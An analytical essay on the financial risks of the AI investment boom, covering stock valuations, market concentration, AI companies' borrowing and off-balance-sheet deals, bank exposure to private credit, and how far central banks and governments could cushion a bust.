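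A price-earnings ratio can be high by past standards and still be justified, because profits may be about to grow faster or investors may have good reason to accept a lower return. The economists therefore estimate what the ratio should be, given measures of expected profit growth, the reward investors want for owning shares and the extra yield on long-term bonds. Each has several reasonable measures, so they try many combinations on random samples from the previous five years of weekly data. This produces 3,600 estimates of fair value for each date. They average the estimates, giving more weight to the versions that fit the data better, and compare the result with the actual ratio.

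In autumn 2025 the fair ratio ranked higher than 81 percent of those since 1990, and the actual ratio higher than 96 percent. IMF staff put the overvaluation at about 10 percentage points. This probably means that shares were about 10 percent too expensive, because a note to the chart defines overvaluation as the percentage difference between the actual and fair ratios. The 15-point gap between the two ranks is a different measure.

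The estimate is less certain than 3,600 calculations might suggest. They all use data from the same five years, and by autumn 2025 AI optimism had been raising share prices for nearly three of those years. A model based on prices from a boom will tend to treat some of them as normal. The estimate also depends on profit forecasts, which would be too high if AI disappointed. If profits came in 20 percent below the forecasts, shares that had looked 10 percent too expensive would really have been about 38 percent too expensive (1.1 ÷ 0.8).

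The estimate also does not show how far shares could fall. If they are 10 percent above fair value, they would have to fall 9 percent to return to it. If they were 20 percent above fair value in 2000, they would have had to fall 17 percent, but the S&P 500 lost 49 percent. Fair value fell as profits collapsed, and frightened investors sold at prices they would have thought cheap a year earlier.

The dot-com comparison is an even worse guide to when share prices might fall. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The S&P 500 doubled over the next three years or so. At the bottom of the crash in 2002, the index was still slightly higher than on the day he spoke.

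### A market that depends on fewer companies

The Magnificent Seven made up 33 percent of the S&P 500 in autumn 2025. The IT sector made up 35 percent, similar to its share during the dot-com boom. This comparison understates the growth in tech's share since then, because the IT sector excludes Alphabet and Meta, which moved to communication services in 2018, and Amazon and Tesla, which are classed as consumer companies.

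The IMF measures concentration as the number of equal-sized companies that would make an index equally concentrated. If all 500 companies in the S&P 500 were the same size, that number would be 500. If seven equal companies made up 33 percent of the index and the other 493 shared the rest equally, it would be about 61. The real number is lower because companies within each group differ in size. On this measure, the index was far more concentrated than in 2000.

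Concentration makes the index depend on a few companies' results. If the seven fell by 40 percent and nothing else changed, the S&P 500 would lose 13 percent. The seven would have to lose about 60 percent to cause, on their own, the 20 percent index drop in the IMF's April simulation. An index drop that large would therefore almost certainly involve investors selling other companies' shares too, as they eventually did after 2000.

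### The 132 percent and the 226 percent

In January 2026, Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that market capitalisation, the total value of listed shares, had risen from 132 percent of US GDP in 2001 to 226 percent. This comparison overstates the rise from the dot-com peak, because American shares had been falling for more than a year by the end of 2001. The ratio was higher at the peak in March 2000, and it can be estimated from stock exchange data and the US national accounts.

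| | Listed US shares, $ trillion | US GDP, $ trillion a year | Ratio, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 16.6 | 9.6 | 173 |
| March 2000 (estimate) | 17.9 | 10.0 | 179 |
| End of 2000 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 147 |
| End of 2001 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 48.5 | 23.7 | 205 |
| End of 2022 | 40.3 | 26.0 | 155 |

The result for the end of 2001 matches the IMF's figure, so the method is probably close to the one its economists used. The estimate for March 2000 starts with the value of shares at the end of 1999, adds the Nasdaq Composite's 24 percent rise to its peak, and assumes that companies on the New York Stock Exchange were worth about the same as in December. This gives a peak ratio of about 180 percent.

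The present ratio is 71 percent higher than in 2001 but only about a quarter higher than in 2000. The comparison with 2000 is more useful because a crash starts from a peak. A given percentage fall in American shares would now destroy about a quarter more wealth, relative to GDP, than in 2000. After the dot-com boom, shares fell by 49 percent, which wiped out wealth worth about 88 percent of GDP. A fall of 39 percent would do the same today.

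The IMF also found that market capitalisation had grown at a similar pace relative to output in the two booms, and the estimate for 2000 supports this. The ratio rose from about 90 percent at the end of 1995 to about 180 percent in March 2000, or about 21 percentage points a year, compared with about 24 points a year between the end of 2022 and January 2026. Part of the later rise was a recovery, because shares had fallen sharply during 2022. The ratio had already passed 200 percent in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

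The ratio of stock market value to GDP can rise because investors pay more for each dollar of profit or because listed companies' profits grow relative to GDP. Applying the S&P 500's forward price-earnings ratio to the whole market gives expected profits of about 7 percent of GDP in March 2000 (180 ÷ 25) and almost 10 percent in January 2026 (226 ÷ 23). On these rough figures, higher profits account for the entire increase since the dot-com peak, and investors pay slightly less for each dollar of expected profit than they did then.

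That is reassuring only if the profits last. Some come from American companies' sales abroad, which aren't necessarily tied to US GDP, and others come from the AI spending itself. If expected profits fell back to 7 percent of GDP and the price-earnings ratio stayed the same, shares would lose more than a quarter of their value.

### The chance of a fall and the damage it would do

Valuations, profits and interest rates mostly indicate how likely a fall in stock prices is, and by these measures the AI boom looked less extreme than the last months of the dot-com boom. But stocks can fall sharply under much less extreme conditions than those of March 2000. The S&P 500 lost 25 percent between January and October 2022, after starting at about 21 times expected earnings.

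Rapid investment also makes a fall more likely, because companies that build quickly have less time to find out whether customers will pay. This comparison has worsened more than any other since Gourinchas made it. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote that the scale and pace of AI investment resembled those of earlier booms that ended in reversals. Fortune (2026) lists the canals of the 1830s, the British railways of the 1840s and the internet as examples. These are fair warnings, but people remember those booms because they ended badly. The cloud companies' first expansion, in the 2010s, also cost huge sums and did not end in a crash.

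The damage depends more on the size of the market relative to GDP and on foreign ownership. Both are higher now than in 2000, which would make the damage worse. There is also more investment to cancel. If the four companies returned to their spending of a year earlier, the cut would equal about 1.2 percent of US GDP. Asian chip exporters would bear a large part of it, as they did in 2001.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt the largest estimates of the harm to consumers. Tax cuts, lower interest rates and rising house prices helped American households keep increasing their spending in 2001 and 2002. In 2022 listed American shares lost about $8 trillion, or roughly a third of a year's GDP, but the United States avoided a recession. Households then still had savings from the pandemic, and employers were hiring quickly. By late 2025 those savings were gone, and households were saving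 less than before the pandemic.

The outcome in 2001 also owed much to the banks, which stayed in good condition through the crash even though telecommunications companies such as WorldCom went bankrupt with tens of billions of dollars in debt. In October 2025 Gourinchas expected banks to withstand an AI bust too, because he saw few links between AI and debt, but AI companies have since borrowed much more.

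## Whether AI borrowing could turn a fall in shares into a credit crisis

Together, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet could still pay for their data centres out of their own cash in the year to September 2026. They borrowed heavily anyway, partly because they expect to spend much more. Many other AI companies have no such profits. The damage from a fall in AI shares would spread much further if these companies also stopped paying their lenders.

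### How losses spread through debt

A shareholder whose $100 of shares falls to $80 is $20 poorer but doesn't owe anyone money, so she can wait for the price to recover. A borrower has to make payments on fixed dates, however badly the investment is doing. When the borrower misses a payment, the lender loses money too, and lenders often operate largely on borrowed money themselves.

When loans lose value, funds that borrowed to buy them may have to sell. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of data-centre loans with $10 million of its own money and $90 million from a bank, which requires that the fund's holdings never exceed ten times its own money. If the loans lose 5 percent of their value, the fund has $95 million of loans and still owes $90 million, so its own money has halved to $5 million. It may now hold only $50 million of loans and has to sell the other $45 million, almost half of what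 it owns. Those sales lower the price of similar loans held by other funds.

Lenders that have lost money also lend less. A bank that keeps $10 of capital for every $100 of loans and loses $1 billion must either find new capital or reduce its lending by $10 billion. It will then refuse loans to house builders and shopkeepers as well as AI companies, and the losses will have become a credit crisis.

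The last two American crashes show how much borrowing matters. The fall in shares after March 2000 wiped out wealth worth about 88 percent of US GDP, but the recession that followed was shallow. Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, totaled roughly $1.3 trillion in 2007, or 9 percent of GDP. Lenders lost only part of that, but the result was the worst recession since the 1930s. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of their own capital, and they relied on loans that they had to renew every few days or even overnight. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the banks had to sell assets or fail.

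### The IMF's growing concern

In October 2025, Gourinchas saw few links between AI and debt, but by January 2026 he was warning that the companies would have to borrow. In their January blog post, he and Adrian added that frequent equipment upgrades could require a lot of extra debt, and that the debts of unlisted AI companies could have consequences "that were not seen during the dot-com era".

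The IMF looked at the borrowing more closely in its April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* and was fairly calm about it. Its economists were mainly concerned with the war in the Middle East and saw AI as a lesser risk. They expected about 70 percent of AI investment through 2029 to come from *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data centres. These companies had strong finances, and investors were eager to buy their bonds. The economists judged the risk to financial stability from the companies' borrowing to be "contained". Power producers and smaller data-centre operators had weaker finances, but the economists thought they mattered less to the financial system.

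IMF staff also tested what would happen if hyperscalers' equipment lasted three years instead of the seven implied by their accounts. If ten of these companies borrowed to replace it, their combined debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the cost of insuring that debt against default would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. If their interest rates rose by the same amount, the extra cost on $1 trillion would eventually be $6 billion a year, which is less than Microsoft's operating income for two weeks. The extra depreciation would reduce profits more, cutting the companies' combined operating margin by over 9 percentage points. Even so, the staff described this as essentially a business risk.

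The IMF's tone changed in October, when it listed a fall in AI shares and debt among three risks that could sharply tighten financial conditions, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Hyperscalers were issuing 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds (bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings), up from less than 1 percent in 2024.

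However, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the IMF said the three risks would not necessarily threaten financial stability on their own. They would become dangerous if weaknesses in the financial system amplified them and lenders cut off credit. Gourinchas had made much the same argument a year earlier, though the amount of debt had since changed.

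### Where the money comes from

Profits are still the largest source of money for data centres. In July 2025 the American bank Morgan Stanley estimated how the world would pay for them through 2028, and the IMF used its figures in April:

| Source of money | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash flow | 1,400 | 48% |
| Private credit, including loans secured on assets | 800 | 28% |
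| Private equity, venture capital and government funds | 350 | 12% |
| Corporate bonds | 200 | 7% |
| Securities backed by data-centre loans or rents | 150 | 5% |
| Total | 2,900 | 100% |

*Private credit* means loans that investment funds and similar firms make directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. Morgan Stanley expected it to supply four times as much as corporate bonds.

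The forecast for bonds turned out to be far too low. The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 percent of investment-grade corporate issuance. The IMF's figure of 10 percent may be higher because it also includes hyperscalers' bonds unrelated to AI.

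Bond sales will probably keep growing. The OECD found that nine hyperscalers planned to spend $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030, according to the business group EACCNY. If they borrowed half of that in the bond market, they would sell about $410 billion of bonds a year, a third more than in 2026. Morgan Stanley puts all AI-related debt issuance worldwide at nearly $570 billion for 2026, according to International Finance's *AI-related debt issuance up for massive surge in 2026, says Morgan Stanley* (2026).

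Investors have readily bought hyperscalers' bonds. IESE Insight reported that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on one day in October 2025 and received orders for $125 billion. In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. Most hyperscaler bonds run for at least five years. This is an important difference from 2008, because a company that has borrowed for 30 years doesn't need to find new lenders during a panic.

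Companies can also rent data centres instead of building them. Under US accounting rules, a lease does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet until it begins. In early 2026, the leases that five large technology companies had signed but not yet begun were worth 113 percent of the companies' adjusted debt, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

### Who owes what in Meta's Louisiana deal

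Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can borrow without reporting a debt. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture to build it for about $27 billion, which covers the buildings, power and cooling systems but not the chips. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, took 80 percent of the venture, and Meta kept 20 percent. A separate company that holds Blue Owl's stake sold about $27 billion of bonds, which it will repay gradually until 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them.

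Meta will rent the whole site, and its rent will pay the bondholders. But Meta can leave when the first lease ends after four years. Few investors would lend until 2049 with only a four-year lease behind the debt, so Meta also guaranteed the value of the site for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, it must pay the difference, up to a limit. Shaping Tomorrow put the guarantee at $28 billion and noted that Meta records no liability for it.

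Suppose Meta's AI products earn much less than it hoped, and it leaves the site after four years. The bondholders are still owed $25 billion, but the site is worth only $10 billion to anyone else. If the guarantee covers the whole debt, Meta pays the $15 billion difference.

| | Commitment | Loss if Meta leaves and the site loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | Lent about $27 billion | None, as long as Meta honours its guarantee |
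| Blue Owl's funds | Own 80 percent of the venture | Much or all of their stake |
| Meta | Rent, a 20 percent stake and the guarantee | Its stake and about $15 billion |

Most of the risk therefore stays with Meta's shareholders, although the debt is not on Meta's books. Meta could bear a loss of $15 billion, about a tenth of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The bondholders would face losses only if Meta could not pay, if the loss exceeded the limit, or if the site lost its value after the guarantee ended.

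To buy the Hyperion bonds, investors demanded a yield about 2.25 percentage points above that of US government bonds. In the same month, they accepted about one point above government bonds on Meta's own 30-year and 40-year bonds. On $27 billion, the difference comes to over $300 million a year, which Meta is in effect paying for the freedom to leave and for keeping the debt off its balance sheet.

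The same kind of structure is much riskier with a weaker customer. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. Developers borrowed from banks to build data centres and leased them to Oracle. Oracle also sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, according to IESE Insight. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent to the developers and interest to its bondholders. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so lenders to these projects depend heavily on Oracle's ability to find other customers.

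### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some AI companies raise money from the firms that sell to them. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which uses Nvidia's chips to provide it.

The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors, most of them hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, they obtained promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The AI companies owe about $320 billion of the debt, Stan reported, and a handful of them account for most of the money and promises.

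These deals worry the IMF because the supplier's investment loses value just when its sales are at risk, which bankers call *wrong-way risk*. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer that has promised to buy $30 billion of chips. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and the sales. Anyone who lent to either company because they expected those sales is also less likely to be repaid. Jason Wu of the IMF called this a "triple whammy".

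These companies' share prices were already linked before the IMF counted the deals. Between early September and the end of December 2025, shares in seven companies at the centre of the deals rose by about 12 percent on average. The IMF estimated in April that 7 percentage points of that rise came from gains in one company's shares raising the others. A fall in one company's shares could lower the others in the same way.

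The $1.4 trillion overstates the threat to lenders, however, because it consists of future orders, and a cloud company that lost them could rent the capacity to others while computing remained scarce. The $650 billion of debt better measures what lenders could lose. It equals about 2 percent of US GDP, compared with 9 percent for subprime mortgages in 2007. Even Georgieva, who warned in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg", said the total was still relatively small, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). The total had grown quickly, though.

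A loss of confidence could also cut off funding before anyone defaulted. EconoTimes cited an estimate by the UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that AI companies would lose $50 billion or more in funding if Nvidia alone pulled back. Companies that relied on that money would then have to order less, including from suppliers that had not funded their customers.

### Why the banks look safe

Banks have lent fairly little to AI directly, and their indirect exposure through private credit also looks manageable. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from large economies, estimated in May 2026 that private credit totalled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion worldwide at the end of 2024. Shaping Tomorrow reported that banks had given private credit lenders about $220 billion in loans and unused credit lines. Commercial estimates of this exposure ranged from $270 billion to $500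 billion.

Only part of that money goes to AI. In *Financing the AI Boom* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimate that private credit loans to AI-related companies total more than $200 billion. The average fund had only a modest share of its money in AI, although the total was growing quickly.

If banks lost a fifth of everything they had committed to private credit, it would be a terrible result for loans spread across hundreds of companies. But American banks alone have about $2.4 trillion of equity to absorb losses.

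| Banks' exposure to private credit | Loss of one-fifth | Share of US banks' equity |
|---|---|---|
| $220 billion (FSB) | $44 billion | 1.8% |
| $270 billion (lowest commercial estimate) | $54 billion | 2.3% |
| $500 billion (highest commercial estimate) | $100 billion | 4.2% |

European and Asian banks would bear some of these losses, so the last column is, if anything, too high. The European Central Bank (ECB) also concluded in November that euro-area banks were well placed to absorb shocks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). It was more worried about some non-bank lenders, such as investment funds, because the safeguards for them are less developed.

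Many holders of AI debt can also keep it when its price falls. Pension funds and life insurers buy long-term bonds to match the pensions they will owe decades from now. If Alphabet's bonds fell by 10 percent, most of these investors would not have to sell, unlike the borrowing fund in the earlier example.

### What the exposure figures miss

Private credit is only one of the ways banks lend to other financial firms. The IMF estimated in October 2025 that American and European banks had $4.5 trillion of exposure to all non-bank financial firms, or 9 percent of their loan portfolios. This included $2.6 trillion in loans and $1.9 trillion in unused credit lines. Most of this exposure is unrelated to AI, but a fund that loses money on data centres may draw on the same credit line that supports its other lending.

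Vamvakidis and Wu noted that private credit funds have promised to lend to companies on demand. Such unused credit lines matter most in a crisis, when frightened companies tend to borrow all they can. The funds would then have to raise cash, some of it from banks, just when their own investors wanted to withdraw their money. A bank's lending can therefore grow during a panic even if it approves no new loans.

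A bank also cannot always tell how much AI debt it is exposed to. Suppose it lends $60 million to a fund, which lends $100 million to a company that is building a data centre. The bank records its loan as lending to a financial firm. An insurer may own part of the same fund, and a pension scheme may hold bonds issued by the company that rents the data centre. All three could lose money if that tenant stopped paying, but no single balance sheet would show the connection. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque, which made trouble in one part more likely to spread to others, according to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

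Circular deals also make the borrowers' sales harder to judge. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such deals obscured the real demand for AI. Lenders normally use a company's revenue to estimate whether it can repay, but revenue from customers that the company has funded itself could disappear as soon as the funding stops.

The mistakes made before 2008 are a reason to take these gaps seriously. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. The loans were small compared with the financial system, but few people knew which banks would bear the losses, so lenders became afraid of all of them. Banks have more capital now, and AI debt is smaller, but in the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators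 require, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The test assumed a general crisis, so it does not show how many banks would fail in an AI bust.

### Where a credit squeeze could begin

Private credit funds were already under strain in 2026. The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* reported that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from some of their funds. Many funds for individual investors allow withdrawals of only 5 percent of their value each quarter. The IMF calculated that in a moderate shock, some of these funds would run out of ready cash after five to seven quarters of withdrawals at that limit. This is much slower than a bank run and gives managers time to collect repayments instead of selling loans cheaply. But the limits can also frighten investors into asking for their money sooner.

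Some of that strain came from fears that AI would succeed. About a fifth of private credit funds' direct loans are to software companies, and investors worried that AI would take those companies' customers. If AI disappointed, software companies might recover while data-centre operators struggled. A fund that lends to both has some protection, because the two kinds of loan are unlikely to go bad for the same reason. A broad rise in interest rates would still hurt both.

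Forced sales would also come from shareholders who have borrowed. Stan reported that by October, hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' margin loans (loans for buying shares) equalled about 15 percent of advanced economies' GDP. Brokers demand more cash when the shares fall, and investors who don't have it must sell. These sales could deepen a fall in AI shares within days, well before any AI company missed a payment.

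The first companies to miss payments would probably be those that constantly need new money, such as OpenAI and the smaller cloud firms known as *neoclouds*. Neoclouds rent out AI chips and have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers. If investors stopped funding these companies, they would have to cancel orders or default within months. Their lenders would lose money, and other data-centre developers would find it harder to borrow. Based on the figures available in late 2026, that kind of squeeze is much more likely than a repeat of 2008. The squeeze would bring down large banks only if losses were several times bigger than the known exposures suggest, or if a hyperscaler got into serious trouble itself.

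## How far central banks and governments could soften the blow

Central banks can ease a credit squeeze by cutting interest rates, which reduces many borrowers' payments and makes new loans cheaper. In January the IMF called for quick rate cuts if AI shares and investment fell, because demand would drop fast. But if the boom continued, central banks might have to raise rates.

The case for raising interest rates during an investment boom rests on the neutral rate, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. In a boom, companies compete for money to build data centres, while shareholders who feel rich save less. Borrowers are willing to pay more, so any given interest rate restrains them less. If the neutral rate is 1 percent after inflation and inflation is 2 percent, the neutral rate before subtracting inflation is 3 percent, and a central bank that sets its rate at 3.5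 percent slightly restrains the economy. If the boom lifts the neutral rate to 2 percent after inflation, the same 3.5 percent becomes a mild stimulus. A bust would lower the neutral rate, which could make an unchanged central bank rate too high.

The January Update was more cautious about interest rate cuts than the blog post. It recommended gradual cuts for countries where demand had fallen and inflation was near target, and more caution where inflation was above target. After a supply shock, such as a jump in energy prices, it recommended waiting for strong evidence that inflation was returning to target before cutting further. By late 2026 the United States and the euro area had both high inflation and an energy shock, so their central banks would cut much more slowly if they followed the Update than if they followed the blog post.

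### Telling a boom from the start of a bust

The last months of a boom look much like the middle of one, with strong investment, profits and hiring. The data also arrive late, and statisticians revise them. In October 2026, Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh said that the estimate of American growth in the first half of the year had gone up from 1.8 to 2.4 percent (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). That revision, 0.6 percentage points, is larger than the loss Gourinchas warned about.

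Policymakers can also read the same data differently. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Warsh was not worried about fast growth, partly because he thought rising productivity would let the economy expand without more inflation. Two of the 12 voters, Beth Hammack and Lisa Cook, wanted to raise rates at that meeting. Alan Greenspan made an argument like Warsh's in 1996 and was right about productivity. But by 1999 he thought shareholders were spending their gains faster than the economy could produce more goods, and the Fed began to raise rates.

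### What the Fed did in 2000 and 2001

The Fed raised its interest rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation. The last increase, of half a point, came two months after the Nasdaq peaked. In November 2000 the Fed still considered inflation the greater danger. Seven weeks later, on 3 January 2001, it cut the rate by half a point at an unscheduled meeting.

The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate 11 times in 2001, from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent. Three percentage points of those cuts came before the attacks of 11 September. The recession had begun in March, but the National Bureau of Economic Research did not announce it until late November. The bureau later determined that the recession had ended that same month.

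The cuts did not stop shares from falling, and they did little for technology investment, because companies with unused fibre-optic cable had no reason to lay more at any interest rate. The cuts did more for housing. *Mortgage Refinancing in 2001 and Early 2002* (2002), by Glenn Canner, Karen Dynan and Wayne Passmore, found that homeowners who refinanced took out about $130 billion in cash and spent roughly half of it on home improvements and other purchases.

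*How Has the Monetary Transmission Mechanism Evolved Over Time?* (Boivin, Kiley and Mishkin, 2010) estimates that in the decades after 1984, a one-point change in the Fed's rate moved output by about 0.7 percent, with the full effect taking around two years. At that rate, the cuts of 2001 would have raised output by about 3 percent by 2003. I consider this a generous guess, because the estimate comes from small, unexpected rate changes and other studies disagree about the size of the effect. The delay is better established, and it means that even prompt cuts would do little for growth in the year of a crash.

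### Interest rates and inflation in late 2026

The Fed entered the 2001 recession with high interest rates and fairly low inflation. Neither the Fed nor the European Central Bank (ECB) was in that position in late 2026.

| Percent | Fed, end of 2000 | Fed, late 2026 | ECB, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 6.5 | 3.75–4 | 2.5 |
| Inflation | About 2.5 | 3.8 (August) | 3.7 (November) |
| Core inflation | Just under 2 | 3.4 (August) | 2.4 (November) |
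| Policy rate minus core inflation | More than 4.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.1 |

By the end of 2001, after all 11 cuts, the Fed's rate was about level with core inflation, which excludes volatile food and energy prices. In late 2026, both central banks' rates were already close to core inflation, and neither bank had yet begun to cut.

Central banks had been raising interest rates rather than cutting them. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* links the Fed's quarter-point increase in September 2026 to soaring energy prices. The Brussels Times' *ECB holds interest rates steady but warns energy costs threaten inflation, growth* (2026) reports that the ECB had also raised its rate before holding it at 2.5 percent in October.

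An oil shock makes interest rate cuts harder to justify because it raises prices while slowing the economy. Central banks can often ignore the direct effect on fuel bills, which stops adding to inflation once oil prices stop rising. The danger is that other firms raise their prices and workers demand higher pay to keep up. The Fed did not face this problem in 2001, because oil became cheaper during the year.

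The ECB has the stronger case for looking past energy prices. Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) attributes 1.89 percentage points of October's 4 percent inflation to energy, and without energy the rate was 2.3 percent. Core inflation fell in November to its level before the war in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). ING's Bert Colijn told clients that firms were mostly absorbing the higher energy costs, but warned that they might only be delaying price increases.

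The Fed has more room to cut rates before reaching zero but a worse inflation problem. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), its economists estimated core inflation at 3.4 percent in August, or 3.2 percent under a new method. They blamed tariffs, energy and other input costs, and technology goods that the AI boom had made more expensive. An AI bust would probably make electronics cheaper again, but it would leave the tariffs in place.

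In January the IMF expected core inflation to return to 2 percent during 2027 in both economies. By October it had pushed that forecast back to mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A severe bust would bring inflation down sooner, and I expect both central banks would then cut rates despite the oil price. The decision would be harder in a moderate bust, like the one Gourinchas described, because demand might not fall enough to convince them that inflation was under control.

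### What the loss would be without rate cuts

The IMF's estimate of a 0.4 percent loss in output assumes that central banks cut interest rates when demand weakens. The IMF has not published how much of the loss these cuts prevent, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose central banks in the model cut rates by half a percentage point, and each point adds 0.7 percent to output after two years. The cuts would then add 0.35 percent by the second year, which is about as large as the original loss. If a third of that came in the first year, the first-year loss without any cuts would be about 0.5 percent instead of 0.4.

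The assumption therefore matters more for the length of a slump than for the figure Gourinchas quoted. It also matters more in a severe crash. If the Fed cut its rate by 3.75 points, almost to zero, the same rule of thumb implies that output would be 2.6 percent higher after two years. That is slightly more than Gopinath estimated the United States would lose from the fall in wealth, which was 2 points of growth in her October 2025 estimate and 2.5 points of GDP in her May 2026 one. The Fed could offset much of that loss, but only if inflation were low enough for it to cut rates nearly to zero.

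Even if central banks cut rates, long-term rates might not follow. The Fed cut its rate by one percentage point between September and December 2024, yet by mid-January 2025 the yield on ten-year government bonds had risen by about the same amount. American mortgage rates depend more on that yield than on the Fed's rate, so the cuts didn't lower borrowing costs for house buyers.

In an October column for Yicai, the economist Nouriel Roubini expected bond yields to stay high, mainly because of the AI boom, if his fairly optimistic forecast held. If he is right, a bust would lower yields because technology companies would stop competing with governments for investors' money. The IMF assumed the opposite in its April simulation, in which investors demanded higher yields to hold government bonds. The direction of yields would greatly affect public budgets as well as mortgages.

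### How much governments could spend

In 2001 the US government was running a surplus and owed investors only about a third of GDP. It sent most taxpayers rebates of $300 to $600 that summer. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found in *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* (2006) that families spent about two-thirds of the money within roughly six months.

US federal debt is now more than 100 percent of GDP, and the government runs a large deficit even in a boom. Euro-area governments together owed about 88 percent of GDP in mid-2025, but Germany owed a little over 60 percent and Italy nearly 140 percent, so their room to spend varies widely. ECB President Christine Lagarde warned in October that uncertainty about public finances could raise borrowing costs, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Holds Rates as Lagarde Warns Fiscal Uncertainty May Curb Consumption*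 (2026).

A single package would add little to interest costs. If the United States borrowed 2 percent of GDP at 5 percent, it would pay an extra 0.1 percent of GDP a year. But if the package alarmed investors into demanding half a percentage point more on all federal debt, the extra cost would eventually exceed 0.5 percent of GDP a year. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the IMF's October report that higher interest payments could limit governments' response to future shocks.

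The IMF wanted governments to rely first on automatic stabilisers. Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl, in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012), estimated that taxes and benefits absorb 38 percent of a general fall in incomes in the European Union and 32 percent in the United States. But these systems respond to lost income, and an AI crash would first destroy wealth. They would do little for shareholders who cut their spending, and would help more once those cuts put other people out of work.

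The IMF also set strict conditions for any new spending. It said governments should direct the money to the households and firms worst hit, set an end date and find the money elsewhere in their budgets, especially if they are already heavily in debt. This would protect public finances, but money taken from another programme adds little to total demand. In a deep slump, I think countries that can still borrow cheaply should ignore the last condition for a year or two.

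### What supervisors could do beforehand

Supervisors have to act before a crash, because a bank that must suddenly raise its capital will lend less when borrowers need money. In January 2026 the IMF asked supervisors to make sure that banks and non-bank lenders checked borrowers properly, especially in technology. For a data-centre loan, that would include checking whether the borrower could still repay if its main tenant left or its chips lasted only three years.

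Two failures in September 2025 had shown why the IMF was concerned. Tricolor Holdings, which lent to car buyers with poor credit, and First Brands, which made car parts, collapsed that month. The IMF's economists blamed opaque financing, weak governance and careless lending, and thought these problems had become more common as private credit grew. Data-centre developers borrow from some of the same kinds of lenders as Tricolor and First Brands did, although neither company had much to do with AI.

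The IMF also urged countries to keep to international standards on bank capital and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds). Those standards include a capital buffer that regulators can raise in good times and release in bad ones, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting lending. By the end of 2025, American regulators had never raised this buffer above zero, and in November of that year they eased a capital rule for the largest banks.

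Private credit is harder to oversee, because funds don't take deposits and most banking rules don't apply to them. Supervisors can still require banks to report which funds they lend to and what those funds own. Better supervision would make a credit crisis less likely, but it would not protect households from a fall in the value of their shares.

### Whether expected rescues encourage risk

People take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose an investor has an equal chance of gaining $30 or losing $40 on AI shares. On average she would lose $5, so she should stay away. If she expects the Fed to step in and halve any loss, she would gain $5 on average, so she buys. When many investors reason like this, the expectation of a rescue helps inflate the bubble.

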